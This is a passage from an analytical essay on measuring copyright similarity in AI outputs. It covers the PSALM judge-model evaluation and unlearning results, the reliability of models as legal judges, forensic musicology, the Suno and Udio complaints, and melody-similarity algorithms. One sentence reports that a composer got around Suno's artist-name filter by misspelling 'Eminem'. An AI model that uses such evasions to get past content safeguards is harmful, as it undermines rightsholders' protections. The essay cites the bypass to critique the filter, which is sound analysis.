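Scharrenberg and Sun tried PSALM on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They had language models translate out-of-copyright passages by eleven pre-1900 Dutch authors into modern Dutch and English. They fine-tuned Llama on about 500 requests for scenes, each paired with a fitting passage, and then tried to make it forget roughly 130 of the passages. They used Negative Preference Optimisation for this, a method that trains a model away from chosen answers and is meant to preserve the rest of its behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was the judge.

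The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for the passages that the model was later supposed to forget. Word overlap combines exact matching with two looser measures, including ROUGE-L.

| Measure | English, before | English, fine-tuned | Dutch, before | Dutch, fine-tuned | Both, after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Style and voice | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
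| Character, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.15 to 0.35 |

Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that fine-tuning made the model appropriate style and structure well beyond verbatim memorization. The fine-tuned scores cannot support this because word overlap was close to 1, which means the model was reproducing the passages. A reproduced passage necessarily has the same plot, characters and style as the original, so giving it high marks was an easy test for the judge model.

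The results after unlearning are more informative because some similarity remained after exact copying had disappeared. But that similarity could have come from the prompts. The fine-tuned and unlearned models received the training requests, which mention characters, settings and events from the source passage, while the original model received prompts describing more abstract scenarios. A model that followed the more detailed request would score higher without having memorized anything. Giving the original model the same requests would distinguish the effect of memorization from the effect of the prompts.

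Scharrenberg and Sun also say a statistical test shows that the unlearned models did not return to their original state. The table they cite compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones on the passages the models were supposed to keep. On those passages, the style and content scores were around 0.8 or higher after unlearning.

Some outputs about the supposedly forgotten passages still received "very similar" or "near-identical" ratings on individual measures, especially for characters and world-building. An average of 0.3 could mean that every output is somewhat similar to its source, or that three in ten are near-copies and the rest have nothing in common with theirs. The difference would matter a great deal to a rightsholder, so an evaluator should report how many outputs received each rating.

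### How far to trust a model as judge

Scharrenberg and Sun validated PSALM on 50 pairs of texts they had prepared, five for each evaluator, with an expected score for each pair. The judge came within 0.1 of the expected score about 95% of the time. They say this shows consistency with their instructions, not agreement with lawyers or courts, and they call validation by legal experts the most pressing next step. They also found that the judge was least reliable on characters and pastiche, where human experts disagree too.

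A Polish experiment suggests what such a validation might find. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, had three language models write a judgment for the examination that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee scored the judgments 37, 30 and 8 out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o, given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored them 88, 90 and 85.

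The two sets of marks were close on language, where the committee awarded 7, 7 and 3 points out of 10 and GPT-4o awarded 8 to each answer. They were furthest apart on the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave every answer 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave every answer 28. GPT-4o's marks were too high and barely differed between the worst answer and the best, so subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected them.

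The pattern is a reason for caution with PSALM. A judge model may be good at noticing similar sentences but poor at deciding whether a shared plot is original or conventional, which requires legal knowledge. The evidence is weak, however, because it comes from three answers and an older judge model, and grading a judgment is a different task from comparing two stories.

Some evidence also supports using models as judges. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. GPT-4o applied precedent correctly and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, which had influenced the judges. A model may therefore apply an explicit rule more consistently than a person. But no explicit rule determines whether two plots are "moderately" or "very" similar, so a model's consistency on that question doesn't show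 that its answers are right.

Until someone tests PSALM against experts, an evaluator can at least calibrate it with negative controls. Scoring pairs of unrelated novels from the same genre would show how high the scores go without copying. Copyright lawyers could also rate a sample of pairs without seeing the judge model's scores.

### Style without a copied plot or character

Even an accurate style score may have no legal meaning. Courts generally let writers imitate one another's style, because a style is a way of writing, not a particular piece of writing. Chen and colleagues say that copying an author's style can infringe, and cite lawsuits over a book that combined Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek* and over a *Star Trek* fan film. But the book closely reworked particular Dr. Seuss drawings, and the film used *Star Trek* characters and settings.

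PSALM's style evaluator compares vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation, rhetorical habits, paragraphing and tone. Some of these features, such as short sentences or frequent questions, do not belong to any author. The Munich court counted parallel construction in favour of "Männer", but as part of fifteen particular words that the model had repeated. It is unclear whose style the scores in the Dutch experiment describe, because language models had translated every passage and may have changed its style.

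A convincing imitation of style also raises PSALM's pastiche score, and pastiche is an exception to infringement in EU law. Similar style can therefore be evidence both for and against infringement. A high style score is useful mainly as a clue that a model may have learned from an author, and an evaluator can then look for copied passages, scenes or characters.

### Characters in generated images

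When a model generates a picture of a character, as with the Darth Vader images, a search for the closest training image may not find one that the output copies, because the model has learned the character from many pictures. The evaluator has to compare the output with the character as it appears across all those works. Haviv and colleagues note that protection of a sufficiently developed character extends across stories and formats.

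In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a man had sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile. The Ninth Circuit treated the car as a character and asked whether it has physical and conceptual qualities, whether it stays recognizable from one appearance to the next, and whether it is especially distinctive. An evaluator can adapt this test by listing the features that persist across a character's appearances and checking which of them a generated image shows.

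The evaluator can also test recognition by showing the images to people who have not seen the prompts and asking them to name the character. The same test should be repeated with images of ordinary figures from the same genre, because a high recognition rate is weak evidence of copying if viewers call any caped man Batman.

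## How forensic musicologists compare two songs

A music generator can copy a tune without repeating anything exactly, much as Llama 2 copied the plot of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. If it produces the melody in another key, with a new voice and new instruments, no stretch of its audio will match the original recording. Songwriters have accused one another of this kind of copying for over a century, and their lawyers usually hire a forensic musicologist, a music expert who compares songs for legal disputes. The musicologist writes out both songs, puts them in the same key, lines up the phrases that seem to match, compares them feature by feature, and searches earlier music for the same material. Each step involves choices that can make the songs look more or less alike.

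The best-known example concerns George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord", released in 1970. In *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd*, a federal judge in New York compared it with "He's So Fine", a song by Ronald Mack that the Chiffons recorded in 1962 (Owen, 1976). He described both songs in the syllables that singers use for the notes of a scale (do, re, mi, fa, sol, la, ti). "He's So Fine" consists essentially of two motifs, or very short phrases. The Chiffons sing sol–mi–re four times, then sol–la–do–la–do four times. In the key of C, these motifs are G–E–D and G–A–C–A–C. The second use of the longer motif has an extra re (D) before the last note.

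"My Sweet Lord" has the first motif four times and the second three times, with the same extra note in the same place. A new passage of about the same length replaces the fourth repetition of the second motif.

### Choosing a version and writing it down

A musicologist first has to decide which version of each song to compare. A claim over a composition may depend on a document, such as published sheet music or a lead sheet, which gives only the melody, the words and the chords. In a 2020 ruling on Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit held that the copy deposited at the Copyright Office defined what the owner of an unpublished 1960s song could claim, so anything that appeared only on the recording was irrelevant.

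This choice mattered in Harrison's case. The singer Billy Preston made the first recording of "My Sweet Lord", and the lead sheet for the copyright application came from that version. When Harrison later recorded the song, he left out the extra note, and it is also missing from the sheet music that followed. Owen found this interesting but legally irrelevant. An analyst who had started from Harrison's own record would have missed one of the most telling similarities.

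Charles Cronin, who runs an online archive of music copyright cases, thinks the written score had too much influence on the result. In his view, Harrison's partly improvised performance made the record popular, and the written notes were banal. But Mack's copyright covered a composition, so the judge could hardly have compared performances. Cronin's objection is more relevant to whether the copied material was important, because a shared tune can be the main part of both scores and still explain little of why people bought either record.

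A song from a music generator has no score, so the analyst has to transcribe it by ear or with software. Singers slide between pitches and sing slightly ahead of or behind the beat, so the transcriber has to decide which written note is nearest. Even the extra note in "He's So Fine" is disputed. Owen called it a grace note, a quick ornament that takes its time from a neighbouring note. Cronin classifies it as an appoggiatura, a note that clashes briefly with the chord before moving to one that fits, and points out that it takes no time from the other notes. An analyst who knows the other song may, without noticing, settle doubtful cases in favour of a match. To avoid this, two people could each transcribe one song without having heard the other.

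### Moving both songs into one key

A key is a home note and the scale built on it. People recognize a tune by the distances between its notes, so they still know it when someone sings it higher or lower. Musicologists therefore transpose one song, shifting all its notes by the same distance, until both songs have the same home note. They can then number each note by its place in the scale, called its scale degree. In the first motif, sol–mi–re is 5–3–2 in any key.

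Transposing melodies to a common key is uncontroversial, but analysts can also disregard the difference between major and minor. UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from its joint suit with Sony against the music generator Suno, compares written-out melodies and treats two notes as the same pitch if they have the same scale degree, even if one is major and the other minor. Under that rule, C–E–G and C–E flat–G match on all three notes, while a stricter analyst would count two matches. A tune moved from major to minor is often still recognizable, which supports the looser rule, but the rule also adds matches between unrelated tunes. The labels disclose the rule in a footnote. Reporting both counts would show how much the measured similarity depends on it.

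Forensic musicologist Brian McBrearty (2023) writes in *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* that ordinary people are bound to find two songs more alike when the key and the instruments are the same. Anyone who plays transposed versions to a jury or a test panel should therefore also play some unrelated pairs prepared the same way, to see how alike those sound.

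### Lining up the phrases

The analyst next chooses which phrases to compare. Songs repeat their lines with small changes, and the analyst can pick the closest version. For example, in the labels' comparison with B.B. King's "The Thrill Is Gone," the opening phrase of one Suno output has the same pitches as the third occurrence of that phrase in King's recording.

Suppose the tune comes from a five-note blues scale and each note is equally likely. Four notes would then match a given phrase by chance once in 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 tries. With three versions of the phrase, the odds are about 1 in 208, and someone who generated 100 songs would have nearly a 40% chance of finding at least one match. Real blues singers favour certain turns of phrase, which makes a coincidence even more likely. A match on four notes is therefore weak evidence of copying, unless the analyst chose the pair of phrases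 in advance or the match continues into the next line. In this example the next phrase is labelled very similar, which strengthens the evidence, though less than identical notes would.

### Comparing pitch, rhythm, stress and harmony

After lining up the phrases, the analyst compares their notes one by one. In their transcriptions, the labels colour a note red if it matches the original in both pitch and rhythm, and orange if it matches in only one. Orange notes need caution because an unrelated tune can produce many of them by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that such a tune matched the pitch of a third of the notes and, independently, the rhythm of half. Two thirds of its notes would be coloured (1 − 2/3 × 1/2), but only a sixth would be red. Red notes, especially unbroken runs of them, are therefore better evidence of copying.

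Metric stress is the pattern of strong and weak beats. The first beat of a bar is usually the strongest, and a phrase that begins there can sound quite different if the same notes begin a beat later. Harrison's experts relied partly on differences in where phrases began and how the repetitions varied. Owen dismissed these differences because they came from fitting words with different numbers of syllables to what he considered the same musical kernel. His choice was defensible, but an analyst who discounts every difference that the words explain should also discount the similarities they explain. This matters a great deal when a claimant has typed the original lyrics into a music generator.

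Harmony is the sequence of chords under the tune. Musicians number chords by the scale degree they are built on, so in C the I chord is C major and the V chord is G major. Owen called the harmonies of the two songs identical, but Cronin disagrees. Both songs alternate between II and V, one of the most common progressions, but Harrison used three-note chords where "He's So Fine" has four-note ones. Under the second motif, Harrison alternated between I and VI, while "He's So Fine" stays on I. Whether the harmonies match depends on how much detail the analyst includes, as with the levels of abstraction in *Altai*.

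McBrearty shows how chords can change the way a shared note functions. A jury found that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams's "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". One comparison in that case matched Gaye's opening line with the line leading into the later song's chorus. Some of the pitches coincide, but Gaye's line is over the I chord, which sounds settled, while the other is over the V chord, which makes listeners expect the music to move on. McBrearty thinks the melodies function in nearly opposite ways, so he would give the matching notes less weight. He also objects to comparisons that ignore rhythm, as some computer methods for scoring melodies do.

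Finally, the analyst compares the lyrics and where each phrase falls in its song. The words of "He's So Fine" and "My Sweet Lord" have nothing in common, but Owen noticed that Harrison's backing singers answer with "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" where the Chiffons sing "dulang".

### Why two ordinary motifs were enough

| Feature | "He's So Fine" | "My Sweet Lord" | Weight on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
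| First motif, sol–mi–re | Four times | Four times | Little; three common notes |
| Second motif, sol–la–do–la–do | Four times | Three times, then a new passage | Little; also in earlier music |
| Extra re | Second repetition of the second motif | Same place | High as evidence of copying |
| Chords | II–V, then I | II–V, then I and VI | Little; very common |
| Sung responses | "Dulang" | "Hallelujah", "Hare Krishna" | Little |

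Harrison's own expert, Harold Barlow, said that both motifs were in the public domain. But Barlow, who had long experience in the field, agreed in court that he had never come across the first motif played four times and then the second played three or four times. All the experts accepted that this pattern was highly unusual. The extra note made coincidence even less likely, because nothing about the two motifs requires an ornament in the second repetition but not in the first or third.

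A combination can be rare even when its parts are not. Suppose, using invented figures, that one earlier song in 20 contains the first motif and one in 50 contains the second. If the two occur independently, about 10 songs in 10,000 would contain both. Perhaps none of those 10 would repeat the first motif four times and then the second three or four times. Assuming independence favors the claimant, because both motifs use only the five notes of the pentatonic scale, which is common in folk and gospel music, and a song with one is probably more likely to have the other. It is safer to search for the whole sequence, which is roughly what Barlow did from memory.

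A motif without such a pattern is much weaker evidence of copying. Cronin describes a failed claim over the theme music for Sally Jessy Raphael's television talk show. The claim rested on three notes, C–A–G in the key of C, and the judge read it as a complaint about a single copied note.

Finding against Harrison required both similarity and access, meaning an opportunity to hear the earlier song. "He's So Fine" had been number one in the United States for five weeks and reached number 12 in England in June 1963. Harrison described improvising over two chords backstage in Copenhagen and finishing his song in a London studio, but he could not remember how either motif took shape. Owen concluded that Harrison's subconscious had supplied a combination that had already worked in the earlier song, and held that unconscious copying still infringes. For a generative model, the equivalent of access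 is having the earlier song in its training data.

### Searching earlier music

Prior art, meaning earlier works that contain the same material, can show that the claimant's phrase was not original or that two people might easily have written it independently. In one appeal in GW Law's archive, the claimant argued that only the first use justified playing the court other songs with the same four-note sequence. The defendants answered that those songs showed how common the sequence was, which made it more believable that their composer had thought of it himself.

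Only music from before the claimant's song can challenge its originality. Later music also helps show that a phrase was common, if it came before the alleged copy and did not borrow the phrase from the claimant.

Barlow published indexes of the themes of well-known works, in which a reader could look up a tune by its notes. GW Law's *New Technology* describes the modern equivalent, search engines for digital collections of themes and full scores. A search for exact pitches and rhythms finds few earlier examples, which favours the claimant, while a search for the general rise and fall of a phrase finds many, which favours the defendant. Collections of written themes may also be poor places to look for pop or rap, because much of the relevant music exists only on records. If a search finds nothing, the musicologist's report should therefore list the collections and search terms used. Its conclusion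 should address separately whether someone copied, whether the copied material was original, and how much it matters to the song.

### Judging how important the shared part is

To judge importance, musicologists ask whether the shared material includes the hook, the phrase listeners are meant to remember. They also consider how often the shared material returns, how prominent it is and how rare it was in earlier music. A tune in the lead vocal at the start of a chorus is more prominent than the same notes in a quiet bass part. In language similar to the judge's in the Ford memoir case, Owen asked Barlow whether the varied three-note structure was still "the same heart, the same essence", and Barlow said it was.

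These considerations can conflict. The three notes in *Newton* occurred once in the score, while the motifs of "He's So Fine" fill most of the song. Repetition shows how large a part a phrase plays in a song, but it doesn't make a stock phrase original, and only the prior-art search can show whether anyone owns the phrase. The extra note in "He's So Fine" was strong evidence of copying but matters little to the song, which remained recognizable after Harrison dropped the note.

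### The comparisons in the Suno and Udio complaints

Record labels have applied the method to generated music in two American lawsuits, one against Suno and one against Udio. They searched for prompts that would lead each system towards a particular hit, typically with the decade, the genre, a description of the artist and words from the song. Then they transcribed selected outputs and set them beside the originals. The Suno examples come from UMG Recordings, and the Udio examples from the complaint that Sony (2025) and other labels filed.

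| Original song | Prompt, apart from the lyrics | Similarity the labels report | Outputs said to resemble it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Johnny B. Goode" (Suno) | 1950s rock and roll, 12-bar blues, energetic male singer-guitarist | In one output, the rhythm of the chorus; in another, nearly the same melody for two lines, with a change between major and minor and two small rhythmic changes | 29 |
| "Rock Around the Clock" (Suno) | 1954 rock and roll, with Bill Haley and the Comets named | Four very similar opening lines, identical in many places, and a nearly identical later line | 10 |
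| "Great Balls of Fire" (Suno) | 1950s rock and roll, Jerry Lee Lewis, Sun studio | The large leap up to "great", and the rhythm of that line | 10 |
| "My Girl" (Udio) | Soul pop, 1964, with hints at the title, the Temptations and Smokey Robinson | Very similar melody and backing vocals, same chords | 3 |
| "American Idiot" (Udio) | Pop punk, California, 2004, with the producer's name | One line of melody identical, another nearly so | 1 transcribed |

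The examples vary in strength. Two whole lines of "Johnny B. Goode" with nearly the same melody would be hard to explain as coincidence. The leap in "Great Balls of Fire" is memorable, but it is a single interval, and a singer imitating 1950s rock and roll might well leap to the loudest word of the line. The labels describe the leap as characteristic of the song, but their complaint does not describe a search for earlier songs with the same leap.

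The labels included the lyrics in their prompts, which complicates all of these comparisons. They say they did this to bring out similarities in melody and rhythm. But lyrics constrain the rhythm, because each syllable needs a note and stressed syllables tend to fall on strong beats. Some of the matching rhythm probably came from the prompts, as some of the five-word matches in the dispute over book copying may have come from the summaries. Pitch depends much less on the words, so identical pitches are stronger evidence of copying than matching rhythms.

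The labels use the transcriptions as evidence that the companies trained on their recordings. They do not allege that these outputs infringe, unless later evidence shows that the outputs contain parts of the recordings. They are suing over recordings, and US copyright in a recording does not cover imitations, so even a perfect match between the written melodies would not establish infringement.

GEMA's claim in Munich, by contrast, covered the compositions, and nobody disputed that Suno had trained on the six songs, according to CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026). The comparison therefore had to show only that the outputs contained recognizable parts of the songs. Suno denied this, argued that copyright did not protect the works, and attributed the outputs mainly to GEMA's prompts. GEMA argued at the hearing that the outputs partly corresponded to the songs in melody, harmony and rhythm, according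 to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music*. GEMA's public statement, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, goes further and calls the outputs indistinguishable from the originals. PPC Land reports that the judges carried out their own musicological analysis in a 143-page judgment.

### The Presley and Eminem suits

In November 2026, Eminem's music publisher, Eight Mile Style, and the owners of rights in Elvis Presley's music each sued Suno. The Presley plaintiffs filed nearly 50 recorded examples with their complaint, according to Henderson's *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (2026). They object to imitations of Presley's voice and identity as well as to copying, and rely partly on a Tennessee law against the unauthorized use of a performer's voice or likeness. Eight Mile Style names "Lose Yourself",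 "Without Me" and "The Real Slim Shady". Its examples allegedly reproduce elements of Eminem's lyrics and vocal style, according to The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026). Neither article mentions a note-by-note comparison.

The method would apply differently to the two sets of songs. A transcription is nearly useless for the claim about Presley's voice because written notes leave out the sound of the singer, so a listening test would be better evidence. A musicologist would transcribe the compositions as usual, but would also have to check who owns each shared tune, because Presley sang many songs that other people had written or already recorded.

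Rap has little melody to compare, so an analyst can divide each bar into sixteen equal slots, mark where the syllables, stresses and rhymes fall, and compare the two songs' patterns and words. This would capture rhythmic choices that are awkward to write in ordinary notation. Eight Mile Style controls compositions, so a resemblance in Eminem's tone of voice would add little support to an infringement claim over them. Shared words and rhyme patterns would be stronger evidence, if Suno's system produced them without someone typing them in.

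### What a matching transcription shows about training

UMG Recordings maintains that such similar outputs would be impossible if Suno had not trained on the labels' recordings. Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits* reports that Suno and Udio object that the labels have not claimed that any output is an identical version of one of their songs. But a melody can be evidence of training without being identical. A close transcription can show that the output's melody probably derives from the song, but not which copy the model learned from. For example, King's 1969 hit "The Thrill Is Gone" was a cover of a song that Roy Hawkins recorded in 1951, so a model could have learned the melody from either recording.

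Details specific to one recording are better evidence of copying than the tune. One Suno output began with the spoken tag that the producer CashMoneyAP puts on his tracks, although the prompt did not mention him. The tag is not part of any genre's style, so the model very probably trained on music he produced, though the tag does not show which track.

A negative control would help in judging the melodies. The labels could write new lyrics in the style of 1950s rock and roll, have songwriters set them to unpublished melodies, and give the lyrics to Suno with the same kind of prompt. A musicologist would then colour the transcriptions without knowing which songs were which. If those for the unpublished melodies were half orange and hardly ever red, the labels would know how much colour to expect by chance. UMG Recordings reports no such control, and its description of the tests does not give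 the number of outputs that bore no resemblance to the target. *Suno is a music AI company aiming to generate $120 billion*, in which the composer Ed Newton-Rex ran his own comparisons, does at least report that his examples generally came from the first two songs generated for a prompt.

The labels now have more direct evidence of how the companies obtained the music. Both amended complaints cite the companies' written answers in the lawsuits as showing that they used software to download recordings from YouTube. Some claims over training may not require similar outputs. In August 2026 a judge let the country singer Anthony Justice's suit against Suno proceed even though his complaint identified no output that sounds like one of his songs, according to Musicologize's *Another Suno Case Without a “Song B” In It*. The transcriptions are still relevant to which songs a system reproduces and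 what users can get from it.

### Automated checks on audio

Transcribing by hand is too slow for the millions of songs a generator produces. The fastest automatic check is an audio fingerprint, the technique behind apps such as Shazam. The software finds the strongest frequencies at each moment of a recording, stores pairs of them with the time between them, and looks for another recording with many of the same pairs in the same order. It can identify a recording from a few seconds of noisy audio. Fingerprinting therefore suits the question the labels left open, whether any output contains parts of their recordings. But a generated performance of "Johnny B. Goode" has a different singer and slightly different timing, so a fingerprint will probably find no match even if every note is the same.

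Other tools use a trained model to turn each clip into a list of numbers and measure how close two lists are. They can catch a re-recorded passage, but two unrelated disco songs may also come out close because they share a tempo and a drum sound. Averaging over a whole song can also hide copying, since a six-second hook is only about 3% of a three-minute song. Cutting songs into five-second pieces avoids this but produces many more false alarms. A three-minute output has 36 pieces, and comparing them with a million songs of the same length takes about 1.3 billion comparisons. Even with one false alarm per million comparisons, the search would wrongly flag about 1,300 pairs for each output.

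When Google introduced its music generator MusicLM in 2023, the company gave the model the openings of training clips and compared its continuations with the real ones. Fewer than 0.2% matched exactly, and about 1% matched approximately. The researchers compared the model's internal codes for the music, not the finished sound, so the figures don't show how often a listener would recognize a tune.

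Suno's published safeguards mainly screen what users put in. Suno told the ABA Journal that it does not allow prompts for specific artists and songs, and that outside companies help it screen uploaded audio and lyrics. Newton-Rex got around an earlier version of the name filter by asking for a rap song by "beminem". A filter on names or lyrics also cannot detect a melody copied under new words, as Mack's was in "My Sweet Lord".

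## How well melody algorithms match court decisions

Two musicologists may compare the same songs differently, but a computer program compares them the same way every time. Since 2009, researchers have tested such programs on songs from decided lawsuits, counting how often a high similarity score goes with a finding of infringement. Published success rates range from about 68% to 94%, mostly from tests on 40 or fewer cases.

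### Percent melodic identity

Percent melodic identity (PMI) is the share of notes that two melodies have in common after a program has lined them up. Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, adapted it from software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. The analyst transposes both melodies to one key and discards the rhythm, which leaves two lists of pitches. The program finds the best end-to-end alignment of the lists, leaving a gap where one melody has an extra note, and counts the places where the pitches agree. If ID is that count and L1 and L2 are the lengths of the melodies, then

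PMI = 100 × ID / ((L1 + L2) / 2)

Here are two invented melodies in C:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First melody | G | G | A | G | E | C | D | E | D | C |
| Second melody | G | gap | A | G | E | E | D | E | D | C |

The melodies have ten and nine notes, an average of 9.5, and eight notes match, so the PMI is 84%. Savage and colleagues ran the method on 20 lawsuits over melodies. Courts had found no infringement in 11 of the 13 pairs that scored below 50%, and infringement in five of the seven that scored above 50%. A 50% cutoff therefore matched 16 of the 20 rulings.

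PMI works less well when the copied part is short. Suppose a songwriter's hook is E, a leap up to C, then B and G, and a music generator opens a different tune with the same four notes:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter | E | C | B | G | A | F | D | F | A | D |
| Generator | E | C | B | G | G | G | E | C | E | G |

The generator has copied the whole hook, but the PMI is only 40%, which is below the cutoff for infringement. Unrelated tunes often score that high. *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin et al., 2023) reports a PMI of 45% for the disputed opening phrase in the "Blurred Lines" case, and calculates that two random melodies from the same scales would be at least that similar about one time in five.

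Local alignment looks for the best-matching passage in two melodies instead of matching them from end to end. Musicologize's *Music Similarity Checker*, a free tool that runs 29 published algorithms on any two melodies, recommends it for a short phrase shared by otherwise different songs. Local alignment would find all four notes of the hook, but it would score four steps of a scale just as highly because it doesn't account for how common the notes are.

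### Weighting note patterns by rarity

Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) had already tried to solve that problem. Their method cuts each melody into short runs of intervals, the distances between successive notes. "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" begins with a repeated note followed by a leap up of seven semitones, and that pair of intervals is one pattern. The method then weights each pattern by its rarity in a collection of 14,063 pop songs:

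weight = log (songs in the collection / songs that contain the pattern)

Search engines use the same formula, called inverse document frequency, to give rare words more weight than common ones. The opening pattern of "Twinkle" gets a weight of 1.57, while a repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones, which occurs three times in the tune, gets only 0.16.

A formula by the psychologist Amos Tversky then combines the weights. If f is the sum of the weights of a set of patterns,

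similarity = f(shared) / (f(shared) + α × f(only in the claimant's song) + β × f(only in the accused song))

The settings α and β determine which song is the reference. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score is the weighted share of the claimant's melody that reappears in the accused song, regardless of what else the accused song contains.

The hook example shows the effect of the weights. For simplicity, count only pairs of intervals, although the published method averages over runs of one to four. Each ten-note tune has eight pairs, and the two tunes share only the two inside the hook. Suppose each of those occurs in one song in 20, which gives a weight of about 3 (using natural logarithms), while each of the other pairs occurs in six songs in ten, which gives about 0.5. Taking the claimant's song as the reference, the score is

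6 / (6 + 3) = 0.67

If the hook's patterns were as common as the rest, the score would be 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The PMI is 40% in both cases.

This is the closest precedent in music for scoring copied material by its distinctiveness, but rarity is only part of what makes a passage important. A rare pattern in the second verse counts as much as an equally rare one in the chorus. The score also depends on length. If the comparison included another 40 common patterns from the claimant's song, the score would fall from 0.67 to 0.21, even though the generator had copied the same hook. As with famous phrases in text, later imitations in the collection could also make an original pattern look common.

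Pendzich and Müllensiefen tested the method on 20 American cases, 13 of which the claimant had lost. The best version matched 18 of the rulings. Müllensiefen and Cason's *Singing from the same sheet* describes a follow-up with 19 cases from the United States and Commonwealth countries. In that study, 37 people did a memory task designed to reveal how similar the tunes seemed to them. The Tversky formula agreed with the courts about as well as the listeners did, and it worked best with the claimant's song as the reference.

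Müllensiefen and Cason also match the parts of the formula to English law. Using the claimant's song as the reference fits the rule in *Designers Guild v. Russell Williams* that whether a part is substantial depends on its importance to the copyright work, not to the defendant's work. Low weights for common patterns fit the rule that commonplace material does not count. Their third match, between rarity and a "substantial part", is less convincing. The judges in the "Colonel Bogey" case cared that the newsreel had used the march's main tune, and they would presumably have reached the same conclusion if the tune had contained no unusual intervals.

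### Listeners and algorithms on the same cases

*Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement* (Yuan, Oishi and colleagues, 2020) asked people to judge infringement, which the first two tests did not. It covered 17 cases, 14 American and three Japanese. Twenty listeners compared the disputed passages as full recordings, as piano versions of the melody, and as printed lyrics. They first read instructions, adapted from those given to juries, which say that copying "a smaller but qualitatively important portion" can infringe. They then rated the similarity from 1 to 5 and said whether the second song infringed.

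On average, listeners agreed with the courts 58% of the time for full recordings, 54% for melodies and 49% for lyrics. PMI matched 12 of the 17 rulings (71%), and so did Musly, an open-source program that compares the overall sound of recordings. Litigated pairs are much harder to judge than random ones. As a negative control, the researchers had mixed in random pairs of songs that nobody had sued over. The listeners' most common score on those was 100%, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their disagreement with the courts.

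The 2023 study covered 40 cases from seven jurisdictions, decided between 1915 and 2018, with 51 listeners. Individual listeners' yes-or-no answers matched the court decisions 57.9% of the time for full recordings, 57.5% for melodies and 51.5% for lyrics, and most listeners were reluctant to say "yes". The study also reports a best accuracy of 83% for people who heard full recordings, against 75% for PMI. To get the 83%, the researchers averaged the 28 listeners' similarity ratings for each case and picked the cutoff that best separated the infringing pairs from the others. The averaged ratings were therefore informative, even though a single listener's verdict was little better than a guess.

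The table sets each result beside the score that a program would get by giving the more common verdict every time.

| Study | Cases | Method | Rulings matched | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendzich and Müllensiefen | 20 | Rarity-weighted patterns | 90% | 65% |
| Savage and colleagues | 20 | PMI | 80% | 65% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2020 | 17 | PMI; Musly | 71% each | 53% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | 40 | PMI | 75% | 55% |
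| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | 40 | Musly | 68% | 55% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | 40 | Average rating of full recordings | 83% | 55% |

All these success rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose each cutoff after seeing the rulings. Even with random scores, a cutoff high enough to clear every defendant would match 65% of the first 20 cases. The 90% is also the best result from eight measures. When Yuan and colleagues applied earlier cutoffs to their 40 cases, PMI matched 27 rulings instead of 30 with the 50% cutoff from 2018, and Musly matched 24 instead of 27 with its cutoff from 2020. A phrase with a PMI of 45%, like the one from "Blurred Lines", would count as infringing under the 2023 cutoff of 44.6% but not under either earlier one.

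Transcription errors can also move a score across the 50% threshold. In 2018, PMI's result did not match the ruling in *Grand Upright v. Warner*, where the court found infringement, so the songs must have scored below 50%. In 2020, after the researchers corrected several transcriptions, the same pair scored 53%.

The gap between 83% and 75% is three cases out of 40, too few to show that people are better than the algorithm. PMI still helped to predict the rulings in a statistical model that already accounted for the listeners' ratings. It also had a correlation of 0.77 with people's similarity ratings when they heard only the melodies. Musly's scores were almost unrelated to the similarity people heard.

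The chance-level agreement between listeners' judgments of lyrics and court decisions is weak evidence about a dispute like GEMA's against OpenAI, where the lyrics were the whole claim. The study included cases that were not about lyrics. The words of "My Sweet Lord" have nothing in common with those of "He's So Fine", so a listener who correctly saw no copying in the lyrics counted as disagreeing with the court. McBrearty asks why lyrics played such a large role in the study when it is unclear how many of the cases were about them. Nearly all the listeners were also native Chinese speakers, and most of the songs were in English.

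Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases*, ran a larger test on 108 cases. Their program learns from more than 18,000 Dutch folk melodies which notes often occur together, treats those groups as words, and weights them by rarity and by a version of Tversky's formula. It matched 94% of the rulings in the 17-case set and 79% (about 31) in 39 of the 40 later cases. PMI had matched 75% (30) of all 40. But Park and colleagues tried seven weightings with several dictionary sizes and normalizations, and the best settings differed between the two sets. The scores followed listeners' ratings more closely than they followed the rulings. Park and colleagues attribute this to factors other than melody, such as lyrics and proof of access.

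### Court rulings as the standard

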